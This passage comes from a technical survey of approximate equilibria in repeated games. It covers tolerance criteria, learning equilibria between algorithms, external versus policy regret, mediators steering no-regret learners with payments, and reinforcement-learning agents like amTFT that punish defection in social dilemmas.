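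Suppose the players plan to take together in round t. A player who takes alone earlier avoids a loss of 1/2, which is worth only δᵗ/2 when discounted to the start of the game. With δ = 0.9 and an ex ante tolerance of 0.05, the players can plan to wait until round 22 or later. But a player who takes alone one round early gains δ/2 = 0.45, measured at that moment. With any contemporaneous tolerance below 0.45, at least one player takes in the first round.

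With both measures, it is hard to explain what kind of player would use them. A player who accepts the ex ante calculation assumes that its partner will cooperate to the end, even though it could work out that the partner will want to defect. This makes sense if the players cannot change their strategies once play begins, but then, as Mailath and colleagues remark, it is hard to see why a strategy should have to remain nearly optimal after every history. The contemporaneous criterion avoids that problem, but a player who can verify that it is within ε of its best response usually knows enough to choose the best response. Players shaped by evolution or imitation might miss small gains, but Mailath and colleagues expect such processes to respond to payoffs over the whole game, which favours the ex ante measure.

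### The tolerance as an error in the payoffs

The contemporaneous criterion is easier to justify if the tolerance represents uncertainty about the payoffs. In the 20-round game, raising the last-round payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4 and lowering the lone defector's payoff in that round from 5 to 4 removes the gain from defecting in the last round. Grim trigger then becomes an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium. Each payoff changes by 1, which is half the original gain.

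The example illustrates a result mentioned earlier, from the 2002 version of Mailath and colleagues' paper. If a game's payoffs are within ε/2 of the modelled ones, its exact equilibria pass the contemporaneous test with tolerance ε. The margin is ε/2 because the payoff from following the strategy may be ε/2 too high while the payoff from deviating is ε/2 too low, which adds up to ε. The converse also holds for pure strategies. Mailath and colleagues prove it by working backwards from the longest histories, adding just enough reward to each prescribed action to offset the best single deviation, and then subtracting ε/2 from every reward.

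The converse fails for strategies that randomise. In the last round, a player who cooperates with 5% probability against an opponent who is certain to defect loses only 0.05 on average. But cooperating still yields 1 less than defecting, so no small change in the payoffs would make it a best response.

Later versions state the result less precisely. The abstracts of *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria, Second Version* (2003) and of the article that Mailath and colleagues published in 2005 refer only to "nearly the same payoffs". The ε/2 margin needs care because the 2002 version applies it to the reward in each round. Suppose one action gives a reward ε higher than another in every round of an infinite game. Lowering the higher reward and raising the lower one by ε/2 each makes them equal, so always choosing the worse action becomes optimal in the altered game. In the original game,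 that choice loses ε/(1 − δ) in total. The ε/2 margin is correct if it limits the change in a player's total payoff from any point in the game onwards.

Ex ante ε-equilibria cannot be interpreted as exact equilibria of a game with slightly different payoffs. If each payoff changes by less than 1, defecting still gives a higher payoff in the last round, so cooperating in that round is not an equilibrium, however long the game is.

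### From long games to infinite ones

The ex ante measure serves a different purpose, connecting long finite games with infinite ones. *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2008; first appeared in 1983) shows that the exact equilibria of an infinite game are limits of ε-equilibria of the same game cut off after a finite number of rounds, as the cut-off moves later and ε shrinks to zero.

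The result requires that events in the distant future have little effect on payoffs, which is true if players discount and the payoff in each round is bounded. For example, grim trigger is an exact equilibrium of the infinite Prisoner's Dilemma at δ = 0.9. If the game is cut off after n rounds, a player can gain 2 by defecting in the last round, which is worth 2 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ at the start. This is 0.27 for 20 rounds, 0.011 for 50 and 0.00006 for 100, so the tolerance needed to sustain the same strategies goes to zero as the game gets longer.

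Without a tolerance this continuity fails, because every finite version of the game allows only defection while the infinite version allows cooperation. Mailath and colleagues add that the tolerance must not shrink too fast as the game gets longer, or the finite games again allow only defection. They also show that the result fails under the contemporaneous criterion, where the finite game unravels whatever its length. Whether a long game with a known end resembles an infinite one therefore depends on when the players evaluate the gain from defecting.

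### Building a threat for the end of the game

Discounting makes the last round negligible in Fudenberg and Levine's result. Benoît and Krishna prove a version of Radner's theorem for players who are very patient and would notice a large total loss. The players' strategies meet both limits described earlier, ε on the average gain and Ω on the discounted total. Benoît and Krishna call the theorem uniform because the same Ω is enough for every target and every ε, if the game is long enough and the players are patient enough.

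They split a repeated game into a long main part and an end-game, and ask whether the end-game contains a large enough threat to deter players from deviating in the main part. A tolerance can create that threat. In the 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the players cooperate through round 18. In round 19 player 1 cooperates while player 2 defects, and in round 20 they swap roles. If either player deviates from this plan, both defect for the rest of the game.

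Under this plan, each player gets 5 over the last two rounds, compared with 2 under mutual defection. A player who defects in round 18 would gain 2 in that round but lose 3 over the next two. The only profitable deviation left is in round 20, when player 1 defects and player 2 is supposed to cooperate. Player 2 can gain 1 by defecting too. Each player gets 1 less from the planned ending than from full cooperation, but the tolerance needed is halved. With a tolerance of 0.1 per round, this kind of ending works in a game of only 10 rounds.

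For their general proof, Benoît and Krishna start with a stretch of play that allows one nearly optimal departure from the single-round equilibrium, and repeat that stretch until the threat is as large as they need. The repeated stretches form an end-game of fixed length, so they hardly affect the average payoff once the main part of the game is long enough.

### Small steps away from equilibrium

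In the Prisoner's Dilemma a player can only cooperate or defect, so cooperating in the last round means passing up at least 1. But firms can cut their output slightly. Benoît and Krishna credit Chou and Geanakoplos with a folk theorem that holds for any positive total tolerance in games where actions vary continuously and some equilibrium of the single round is inefficient.

Suppose two firms produce at no cost and the price is 12 minus their total output. Without cooperation each produces 4 and earns 16, while in a cartel each produces 3 and earns 18. If both cut their output from 4 by x, each earns an extra 4x − 2x², and a firm that then deviates optimally gains a further 2.25x². When x is small, the gain from cooperating is much larger than the gain from cheating. The firms can therefore cooperate slightly in the last period, and the prospect of losing that extra profit deters a larger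 deviation in the second-to-last period. That in turn supports more cooperation in the period before it.

The table shows how low each firm's output can be if the firms do not discount future profits and they answer any deviation by each producing 4 from then on.

| Period | Total tolerance 0.0225 | Total tolerance 0.000225 |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 3.90 | 3.99 |
| Second to last | 3.58 | 3.87 |
| Third to last | 3.12 | 3.51 |
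| Fourth to last | 3 | 3.05 |
| All earlier periods | 3 | 3 |

Making the tolerance a hundred times smaller shortens full cooperation by only one period. Conlon (1996), in *Cooperation for pennies*, proves that smooth games in general behave this way. Very small tolerances support full cooperation until very near the end, and even the behaviour near the end depends little on their exact size. The objection about the last round no longer applies here, because the gain from defecting in that round is within the tolerance.

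A small payment can replace the tolerance. Benoît and Krishna show that firms in the standard linear model of competing producers need only a penny to divide at the end. Each firm announces a division, and they receive the money only if their announcements match. If the firms are patient enough and the game is repeated enough times, the threat of losing the penny can support any outcome that gives each firm more than its minmax payoff.

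### The punishers' incentives

In these examples the players punish by returning to an equilibrium of the single round, so nobody gains by refusing to punish. If punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, the tolerance also has to cover that loss. In the game discussed earlier, the second player gets −2 per round by punishing a defector but would get −1 by continuing to cooperate. Over 20 undiscounted rounds, a tolerance of 0.1 per round lets the player forgo 2 in total. If the rule requires mutual defection from round 2 to the end after a defection in round 1, the second player has to forgo 19. The first player can therefore expect it to refuse, and has no reason to fear the punishment.

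Perfect ε-equilibrium rules out such a threat because its limit applies after every history. Two rounds of punishment would satisfy that limit. They would lower the second player's payoff by 2 and the first player's by 4, which is more than the 1 the first player gained by defecting.

Players who retaliate must also be willing to return to cooperation afterwards. Near the end of the game, the injured player may prefer to defect at once rather than cooperate for the few rounds that remain. Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2026), in *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players*, take this into account when they calculate how long retaliation should last.

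### Limited retaliation between unequal players

Parilina and colleagues let the two players differ in patience and in how much they gain by defecting. The players begin by cooperating. If one defects, both defect for m rounds and then return to cooperation. After a second deviation by either player, both defect until the end of the game. If both players defect at the same time, that counts as two deviations, so cooperation does not resume.

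Let a be the payoff from mutual cooperation, d the payoff from mutual defection and bᵢ what player i gets by defecting alone. Each player must be patient enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation in the infinite game. The length of retaliation then has to meet two conditions. The defection and the retaliation together must leave the deviator no better off than cooperation would have, which sets a minimum length. The injured player must prefer resuming cooperation to defecting as soon as retaliation ends, which sets a maximum. Without discounting, if player i defects in round t of T, the conditions are

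(bᵢ − a)/(a − d) ≤ m ≤ T − t − 1 − (bⱼ − a)/(a − d)

In the 20-round game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this gives 1 ≤ m ≤ 18 − t, where t is the round of the defection and m is the number of rounds of retaliation. After a defection in round 1, retaliation can last from 1 to 17 rounds. After a defection in round 17, it must last exactly one round. After a later defection, no length meets both conditions, so the players defect until the end.

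With discounting, the range becomes Mᵢ − 1 ≤ m ≤ T − t − Mⱼ. A player's M is the logarithm, to base ρ, of [a − ρd − (1 − ρ)b]/(a − d), where ρ is the player's discount factor and b is its payoff from defecting alone. The minimum depends on the deviator's temptation and patience, and the maximum depends on the injured player's. Greater temptation narrows the range, while greater patience or a higher payoff from cooperating widens it.

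Even when the two conditions hold, each player i still gains by defecting in the last round. The gain is bᵢ − a measured in that round, or ρᵢᵀ⁻¹(bᵢ − a) discounted to the start. By either measure, the strategies are a perfect ε-equilibrium if the total tolerance is at least the larger of the two players' gains.

Parilina and colleagues reach this result by checking only single deviations. Small gains from several deviations can add up, so this check is not always sufficient for ε-equilibria of finite games, although they claim it is. It is sufficient for their strategies, because the retaliation cancels any gain from an early first deviation, and a second one ends cooperation for good. A player can therefore profit from only one defection, and does best to make it in the last round.

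In the numerical examples, the game lasts 20 rounds, with a = 10 and d = 3. The table gives the shortest retaliation that meets the conditions, the last round in which a defection can be followed by renewed cooperation, and the total tolerance required by each measure. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for player 1.

| Payoff from defecting alone | Discount factors | Shortest retaliation | Last round | Tolerance, ex ante | Tolerance, contemporaneous |
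|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 15 | 0.9, 0.45 | 1, 3 | 15 | 0.675 | 5 |
| 16, 11 | 0.8, 0.8 | 2, 1 | 16 | 0.086 | 6 |
| 16, 11 | 0.47, 0.99 | 5, 1 | 13 | 0.826 | 6 |
| 16, 11 | 0.9, 0.2 | 1, 1 | 17 | 0.811 | 6 |

Deterring a less patient player takes longer retaliation, but that player's last-round gain requires a smaller ex ante tolerance. In the first example, deterring the impatient player takes three rounds of retaliation, and deterring the patient player takes only one. The impatient player's last-round gain, however, is worth about a millionth of a unit at the start of the game, so the patient player determines the ex ante tolerance. In the third example, player 2 determines the ex ante tolerance, although it gains only 1 by defecting and player 1 gains 6. The contemporaneous measure depends only on the temptation to defect.

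Within the permitted range, the length of retaliation does not affect the tolerance required. Players who might defect by mistake therefore do best to choose the shortest one, which restores cooperation soonest. They could shorten it further by letting a defector keep a small gain from defecting early, but Parilina and colleagues use the tolerance only for the end of the game.

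## From 2003: learning algorithms as the players' strategies

So far, the players have known the game's payoffs and could work out in advance what they would gain by deviating. Software agents often have to learn the payoffs by playing. Their designers choose a learning algorithm, a rule that determines the agent's next move from everything it has observed.

*Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004; shorter version 2003) treats the choice of learning algorithm as a move in a game between designers. Economists had mostly asked whether simple learning rules would lead people to an equilibrium. They assumed that everyone used the same rule, and did not require the rule itself to be a good choice. Brafman and Tennenholtz accept this approach for studying people, who are built alike, but see no reason to expect agents from different designers to use the same algorithm. They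 also require the algorithms to work in every game with a given number of actions, without assuming which games are likely.

### Learning equilibrium and its efficient version

Let π and ρ be the algorithms of players 1 and 2, and let Uᵢ(π, ρ, T) be player i's expected average payoff over the first T rounds, without discounting. As T grows, this approaches a long-run average, Uᵢ(π, ρ). (If it keeps fluctuating, Brafman and Tennenholtz take the lowest level to which it keeps returning.) The two algorithms form a learning equilibrium if, for every possible payoff table and all alternative algorithms π′ and ρ′,

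U₁(π′, ρ) ≤ U₁(π, ρ) and U₂(π, ρ′) ≤ U₂(π, ρ)

This definition allows no gain from deviating in the long-run average. But that average ignores any finite number of rounds, so a deviator could profit for a billion rounds before the punishment took effect. Brafman and Tennenholtz argue that an agent that gains now and loses only in the very distant future is hardly irrational.

Their efficient learning equilibrium therefore adds a time limit, and with it a tolerance ε and a failure probability p. (They write δ for the failure probability, which here stands for the discount factor.) For every ε above 0 and every p between 0 and 1, there must be a number of rounds T such that two conditions hold for every payoff table and every t ≥ T. If both players keep to their algorithms, each must get nearly what it would get in some Nash equilibrium of the single round, Nᵢ:

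Uᵢ(π, ρ, t) ≥ Nᵢ − ε

If player 1 instead switches to π′ in round l, then, except with probability p, its average t rounds later must satisfy

U₁(π′, ρ, l + t) ≤ U₁(π, ρ, l + t) + ε

The same applies to player 2. T must grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/p and the number of actions k, so halving the tolerance multiplies T by at most a roughly constant factor. The definition needs a failure probability because a punisher may have to randomise, and a deviator can then be lucky for a while.

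The same pair of algorithms must satisfy the conditions for every positive ε, though they take longer to do so when ε is smaller. For Radner's firms, by contrast, ε was a fixed amount that a deviator could gain.

### Exploring and punishing in an unknown game

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that an efficient learning equilibrium always exists if both players observe all actions and payoffs. Their algorithm starts with k² rounds of exploration. Player 1 plays each of its k actions k times in a row, while player 2 cycles through its k actions, so that every combination occurs once. Both players then know the game, so they compute a Nash equilibrium of the single round, using a shared rule to pick one if there are several, and play it from then on.

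If one player deviates from this plan, the other tries to minimise the deviator's payoff, possibly before it knows the game. The punisher assumes that any combination of actions it has not yet seen gives the deviator nothing, computes the best punishment on that assumption, and corrects its payoff table whenever it sees a new combination. The deviator can expect more than its minmax payoff only in a round that reveals a new entry in the table, which can happen at most k² times.

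In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, exploration takes four rounds. Player 1 cooperates twice and then defects twice, while player 2 alternates between cooperating and defecting. Each earns 9 in total. If player 2 defects in round 3, when it should cooperate, it gets 1 instead of 0. Player 1 then defects forever, and player 2 gets 1 in round 4 and in every later round. By the end of round 4, player 2 has 10 instead of 9.

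Player 1 cannot take this gain back, because the only Nash equilibrium of the single round is mutual defection, which gives player 2 a payoff of 1 per round, the same as the punishment does. Player 2 therefore stays ahead by 1 forever, and its average gain after t rounds is 1/t. Brafman and Tennenholtz include the tolerance for games like this one, in which the equilibrium payoff equals the minmax payoff. They note that in all other games one could require the deviator to end up worse off.

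From the tenth round on, this gain is within a tolerance of 0.1. But the general proof's bound on the waiting time grows roughly as k¹⁶/ε⁷, and is about 5 × 10²² rounds for this game and tolerance. The bound is polynomial, as the definition requires, but no practical agent could wait that long.

The definition also leaves out the punisher's incentives. It measures gains only from the start of play, so in games where punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, the punisher might prefer to stop.

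### What the players must observe

Brafman and Tennenholtz show that when the game is unknown, an efficient learning equilibrium may not exist if players see every action but not each other's payoffs.

They compare two games in which player 1's payoffs are identical and player 2's differ. The only equilibrium gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 1 and 500 in the first game, and 6 and 9 in the second. Player 1 can tell the games apart only by how player 2 behaves, so when they are playing the second game, player 2 can act as if it were the first. Player 1 adapts, and player 2 gets 10 per round instead of 9. However long they play, player 2's average gain stays at 1, which exceeds any tolerance smaller than 1.

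If the players always receive identical payoffs, neither has any reason to mislead the other, and each needs to see only its own action and payoff. They play at random until they have very probably tried every combination of actions, and then each repeats the action it was playing when it first got its highest payoff.

### Cooperation as the target

An efficient learning equilibrium does not have to be cooperative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the algorithm above explores for four rounds and then defects forever. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore define a second version, the Pareto efficient learning equilibrium, in which the players' combined payoff must come within ε of the highest possible total. Under this version, players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate after exploring and answer any deviation with permanent defection. The player that gained 1 by defecting in round 3 is now behind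 from round 5 on, because it gets 1 per round instead of 3.

In less symmetrical games, the outcome with the highest total payoff can leave one player below its minmax payoff, so the players are also allowed to pay each other. The payment in Brafman and Tennenholtz's proof sketch is not always large enough. Suppose this outcome gives the players 10 and 0, while their minmax payoffs are 8 and 1. The total surplus over the minmax payoffs is 1, and in the sketch player 1 pays half of it. Player 2 then has 0.5, which is less than its minmax payoff, so it would rather deviate. A payment of 1.5 works, since it leaves each player 0.5 above its minmax payoff. In general, the player with the larger surplus should pay half the difference between the two surpluses.

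Permanent punishment is a harsh response to an agent that is still learning and may defect just to see what happens. *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) limits the retaliation and extends learning equilibrium to games that move through a series of states, such as a game in which two players cross a grid. Each agent uses Q-learning to estimate what a player gets by cooperating, by defecting and under retaliation. After a defection, the others retaliate just long enough to cancel the gain. Parilina and colleagues use the same rule to set the shortest retaliation when players do not discount future payoffs.

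In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that pursued only their own reward did well against these cooperators at first, but retaliation eventually made selfish play unprofitable. For the method to work, all agents must see all actions and rewards, and they must tell one another when they are exploring so that no agent mistakes exploration for defection. The method also assumes that only one agent deviates at a time. Versions for deep reinforcement learning came later.

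Brafman and Tennenholtz left open whether existing learning algorithms are in equilibrium with themselves. *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (2024) shows that two classic ones, fictitious play and regret matching, are not. Fictitious play responds to how often the opponent has played each action in the past. The paper calls an algorithm c-rational if a player facing copies of it can multiply its payoff by at most c by switching to another algorithm, and neither of the two is c-rational for any constant c. The paper also presents two algorithms that are 1-rational, which means a player facing copies of them can't gain by switching.

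### Low regret rules out cooperation

Regret matching belongs to a large family of algorithms that aim for low regret. The usual measure, external regret, is the shortfall against the best single action in hindsight, with the opponent's moves held as they were. If player i chose aᵢᵗ in round t and its opponent chose bᵗ, the external regret after T rounds is

R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ [uᵢ(a, bᵗ) − uᵢ(aᵢᵗ, bᵗ)]

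An algorithm has no regret if its average regret, R(T)/T, goes to zero whatever the opponent does. Low average regret rules out lasting cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although it resembles ε-equilibrium in that a player could have gained at most ε by acting differently.

Compare a player's record with permanent defection. In a round in which both players cooperated, defecting would have given it 5 instead of 3, which adds 2 to its regret. In a round in which it cooperated and the other defected, defecting would have given it 1 instead of 0, which adds 1. Rounds in which it defected add nothing. Each round of cooperation therefore adds at least 1, and

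number of rounds in which the player cooperated ≤ R(T)

If a player's average regret is at most ε, the player cooperated in at most a fraction ε of the rounds, and both players cooperated in at most a fraction ε/2 of them. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, both cooperated in at most one round in twenty.

Standard algorithms reach low regret quickly. One of the best known, multiplicative weights, shifts probability towards actions that would have done well in the past. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its regret over T rounds is at most √(T ln 2). For payoffs between 0 and 5, the bound is five times as large, which allows about 416 rounds of cooperation in the first 10,000 and about 4,200 in the first million.

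The derivation requires no assumption about the opponent, so it holds even against tit-for-tat, where steady cooperation would give the player a much higher payoff. The calculation holds tit-for-tat's past moves fixed, as if the player could have exploited its cooperation in every round, although tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first defection.

### Counting the opponent's reaction

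Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that external regret is not meaningful when the opponent adapts. It compares the player's result with an impossible case where the player makes different moves but the opponent still reacts to the ones the player actually made. An algorithm may even be "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad", they write, because it can keep its regret low by provoking the opponent into making every action equally bad.

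They propose policy regret instead. It compares the player's payoff with what it would have earned by playing the same action in every round, taking into account how the opponent would have reacted. The table gives both measures for 100 rounds against tit-for-tat.

| Player's behaviour | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |

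The two measures rank the players in opposite order because external regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, while policy regret holds the opponent's strategy fixed and lets the moves change. The deviation gain in the definition of ε-enforceability also holds the strategy fixed. Limiting a player's gain to ε supports cooperation only if the gain accounts for the punishment that would follow defection.

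Policy regret is harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against opponents with unlimited memory. For instance, an opponent might use the player's first move to decide whether to be generous or hostile for ever. Brafman and Tennenholtz had made the same point with the Prisoner's Dilemma. One possible opponent copies the player's first move for ever, another does the opposite for ever, and the player must make that move without knowing which opponent it faces. Grim trigger causes a similar problem for a learner, because trying defection once ends cooperation for good.

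If the opponent remembers only the last m moves, there is a simple remedy. The player divides the game into batches of τ rounds, repeats one action throughout each batch and gives its learning algorithm only the average result. By the end of a long batch, an opponent with a short memory is reacting to the current action alone. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) after J rounds, the policy regret of the new one is at most

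τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer batches reduce the second term but leave the algorithm fewer results to learn from. With the usual regret of order √T, the best batch size gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3), so the average policy regret still goes to zero, but more slowly.

Against tit-for-tat, batches of three rounds are long enough to make cooperation the better choice, whatever the player did in the previous batch. After a cooperative batch, cooperating again earns 9, while defecting earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. After a batch of defection, cooperating earns 0 + 3 + 3 = 6, while defecting again earns 3. The same low-regret algorithm that would have learned to defect therefore learns to cooperate.

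A player generally cannot satisfy both standards. If its average external regret against tit-for-tat is ε, it cooperates in at most a share ε of the rounds, and so does tit-for-tat, apart from the first round. The player then averages at most about 1 + 4ε per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation, so its average policy regret is at least about 2 − 4ε. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove a general result of this kind by constructing an opponent against which every sequence of play with low regret by one measure has high regret by the other.

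They also show that the conflict disappears when both players use stable low-regret algorithms, whose behaviour changes little in response to the opponent's last few moves. Multiplicative weights is one such algorithm. Two such learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma end up defecting, yet both have low policy regret, because a few cooperative moves by either one would not have led the other to cooperate. Taking the opponent's reactions into account makes cooperation worthwhile only if the opponent reacts strongly enough.

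### Steering learners with payments

An outsider can also change what low-regret learners do by paying them. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator that watches a repeated game and may add to the players' payoffs but not reduce them. The mediator aims to lead the players to a particular equilibrium while its average payment per round goes to zero.

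Suppose two hunters each get 1 if both hunt a stag, while a hunter who goes after hares gets 1/2 and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria, and learners may settle on hares. The mediator promises each hunter a small bonus α for hunting the stag, plus 1 if the other hunts hares. Hunting the stag then yields 1 + α whatever the other does, and low-regret learners converge on it. Once they have, the mediator pays only the bonus. The promised payment of 1 works like the threat of punishment in a trigger strategy, because it changes the hunters' behaviour but the mediator rarely has to pay it.

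If the bonus is too small, learners can ignore it and still keep their regret within the allowed bound. With regret of order √T, Zhang and colleagues set α at about T^(−1/4). The average payment and the distance from the target then both shrink at that rate. If the game lasts 10,000 times as long, the average payment falls to a tenth, while the total payment grows a thousandfold. No fixed total budget is enough for every length of game. In their counterexample, the learners leave the worse equilibrium only in rounds in which the mediator would have to pay out more than 1/2. A budget of B allows at most 2B such rounds.

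How fast the payments shrink depends on what the mediator can observe. In a game with several stages, the mediator can learn only part of the players' strategies from their moves, because nobody sees what a player would have done in situations that never arose. Zhang and colleagues show that the mediator can still steer the players, but only if the largest payment it can make in one round grows with the length of the game.

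*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) considers a mediator that sees only the path of play and does not know the players' payoffs. The mediator learns the payoffs by offering payments, computes its preferred equilibrium and steers the players there by recommending actions and paying those who comply. Each round has a label, and the learners must have low regret separately for the rounds with each label. The table shows how the guaranteed bounds shrink as the number of rounds T grows, leaving out factors that depend on the game.

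| Source | What the mediator observes | Target | Distance from target | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Full strategies | Known in advance | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Full strategies | Computed during play | T^(−1/6) | T^(−1/6) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Path of play only | Known in advance | T^(−1/8) | T^(−1/8) |
| Yorulmaz and Başar | Path of play only, payoffs unknown | Computed during play | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/8) |

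At a rate of T^(−1/8), the game must last 256 times as long to halve the average payment.

Unlike all these targets, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium of the game without payments. Each player gives up 2 in every round of mutual cooperation, so the mediator must keep paying each player about 2 per round to sustain cooperation between low-regret learners. That is 4 in total, as much as the players together gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) finds the same obstacle in a game of investment under uncertainty, where some targets require constant payments even if the mediator also controls what the players learn about the state of the world.

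Constant payments can still be worthwhile for a mediator that values the outcome enough. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, assume that the mediator maximises its own benefit minus what it pays. A mediator that values mutual cooperation at 10 per round could pay 4 and keep 6. If it does not know the players' payoffs, it can first estimate them to within ε, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². The estimated difference between two actions' payoffs can then be wrong by 2ε, so the mediator adds at least 2ε to each payment to make sure nobody deviates.

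The players can also pay each other. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) gives an example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two low-regret agents would, without payments, end up defecting and get 1/3 each. The first agent's owner has it pay the second slightly more than 1/3 for cooperating. The second agent learns to cooperate while the first continues to defect, and both owners are better off. This is an ε-equilibrium between the owners, since the first could always gain a little by bringing the payment closer to 1/3. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a payment just above 1 has the same effect on the agents. The payer gets almost 4 and the other player just over 1, for a total of 5 per round, compared with 6 under mutual cooperation.

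## From 2017: reinforcement learners that detect and punish defection

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can see immediately whether the other cooperated, but in a video game or a market, cooperation takes a whole course of action, and no single move is labeled as cooperation or defection. Agents for such settings usually learn by deep reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train a neural network to choose actions that work. The result is a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation.

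Agents that each maximise their own reward usually learn to defect against each other. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018; first version 2017) found this even in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where the learners remembered the last round and could have learned tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Garrido-Merchán points out that a policy without memory can sustain only mutual defection, so reported cooperation rates depend on an agent's memory and discount factor as well as its learning algorithm. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore write the memory and the punishment rule by hand, and use training only to learn how to cooperate and how to defect.

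### A running account of the partner's gains

Their method is approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. Before deployment, the designer trains two pairs of policies by letting agents play each other. In one pair, each agent receives the sum of both players' rewards, which produces cooperative policies. In the other, each receives only its own reward, which produces selfish ones. The finished agent then plays a single long game with an unknown partner, and at each step it does the following:

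1. It estimates what the partner gained by its latest action, compared with the action that the cooperative policy prescribes, if both cooperate from then on.
2. It adds this estimate to a running sum, W.
3. If W is at or below a threshold H, it keeps cooperating.
4. If W exceeds H, it works out how many steps of defection would cost the partner more than αW, where α is a number above 1. It plays the selfish policy for that many steps, resets W to zero and cooperates again.

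In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and with δ = 0.9, H = 2 and α = 1.2, the partner's first defection gains 2. This raises W to the threshold but not above it, so the agent does not punish. A second defection raises W to 4, and the punishment must then reduce the partner's discounted payoff by more than 1.2 × 4 = 4.8. Two rounds of mutual defection reduce it by only 2 + 1.8 = 3.8, while three reduce it by 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42, so the agent defects for three rounds.

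The threshold H caps the partner's total gain, however it times its defections, provided the estimates are exact and α is at least 1/δ. While W stays at or below H, the discounted gains cannot add up to more than H. If an action pushes W over H, the partner loses everything in the account, and the new allowance after the reset at best replaces the one it lost. The partner therefore does best to use up its allowance once and then cooperate, which in the example gains it 2 in total, or 0.2 per round. Under a punishment of fixed length, a small gain can recur forever, but here the account carries over from one offence to the next, which keeps the total within H.

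Lerer and Peysakhovich's theorem applies only to an idealised agent with exact estimates and H = 0. It requires that, in every state of the game, permanent mutual defection would lower a partner's total discounted payoff by more than d*/δ, where d* is the most the partner can gain by any single action. When this condition holds, a partner that knows everything does best to cooperate whenever the agent does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the condition is 2/(1 − δ) > 2/δ, or δ > 1/2, the same threshold as for grim trigger.

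A working agent needs a positive H because its estimates are noisy. It simulates the game many times from the current state, half with the partner's actual action and half with the cooperative one, and compares the partner's average rewards. A higher H allows for more error but gives the partner more room to cheat. A higher α deters defection more strongly but makes false alarms more harmful. Raising H cannot rule out false alarms in a long game, because errors that average zero still make the sum wander, and it will eventually cross any fixed threshold. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that long simulations made the estimates so variable that their version of the agent punished partners that had not defected, so they compared immediate rewards instead.

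Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in Coins, a game in which two players move around a five-by-five grid. A player gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The table gives average points per game. The third column compares the strategy's score against a constant defector with what another defector would score against the same opponent. The last column shows how much more the strategy's partner scores by always cooperating than by always defecting.

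| Strategy | Against itself | Against a defector | Partner's benefit from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only amTFT makes its partner score higher by cooperating than by defecting. Grim trigger does as badly as constant defection because it compares actions, so it treats a partner that takes a different but equally good route to a coin as a defector. amTFT compares the values of actions, so such a move adds almost nothing to its running total of the partner's gains from defecting. amTFT still loses 16 points to a defector, because it returns to cooperation after every punishment and the defector exploits it again. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment to limit this loss.

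The last column compares only two ways of playing, and a different deviation might earn a higher reward. In a harder test, the researchers kept amTFT fixed and trained a new selfish agent against it in Coins. The new agent learned to cooperate with amTFT, but it learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated. This test comes closer to measuring the best deviation, though there may be a profitable one that the agent didn't find. The researchers could not repeat the test in their second game, a version of Pong, because training became unstable with players as patient as that game required.

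### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

amTFT has to see the partner's actions and know the partner's rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, describe a simpler agent that watches only its own average reward. It cooperates while this average is above a threshold and plays the selfish policy while it is below. The threshold is

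(1 − λ) × (own average if both cooperate) + λ × (own average if the partner exploits it)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how large a shortfall the agent allows.

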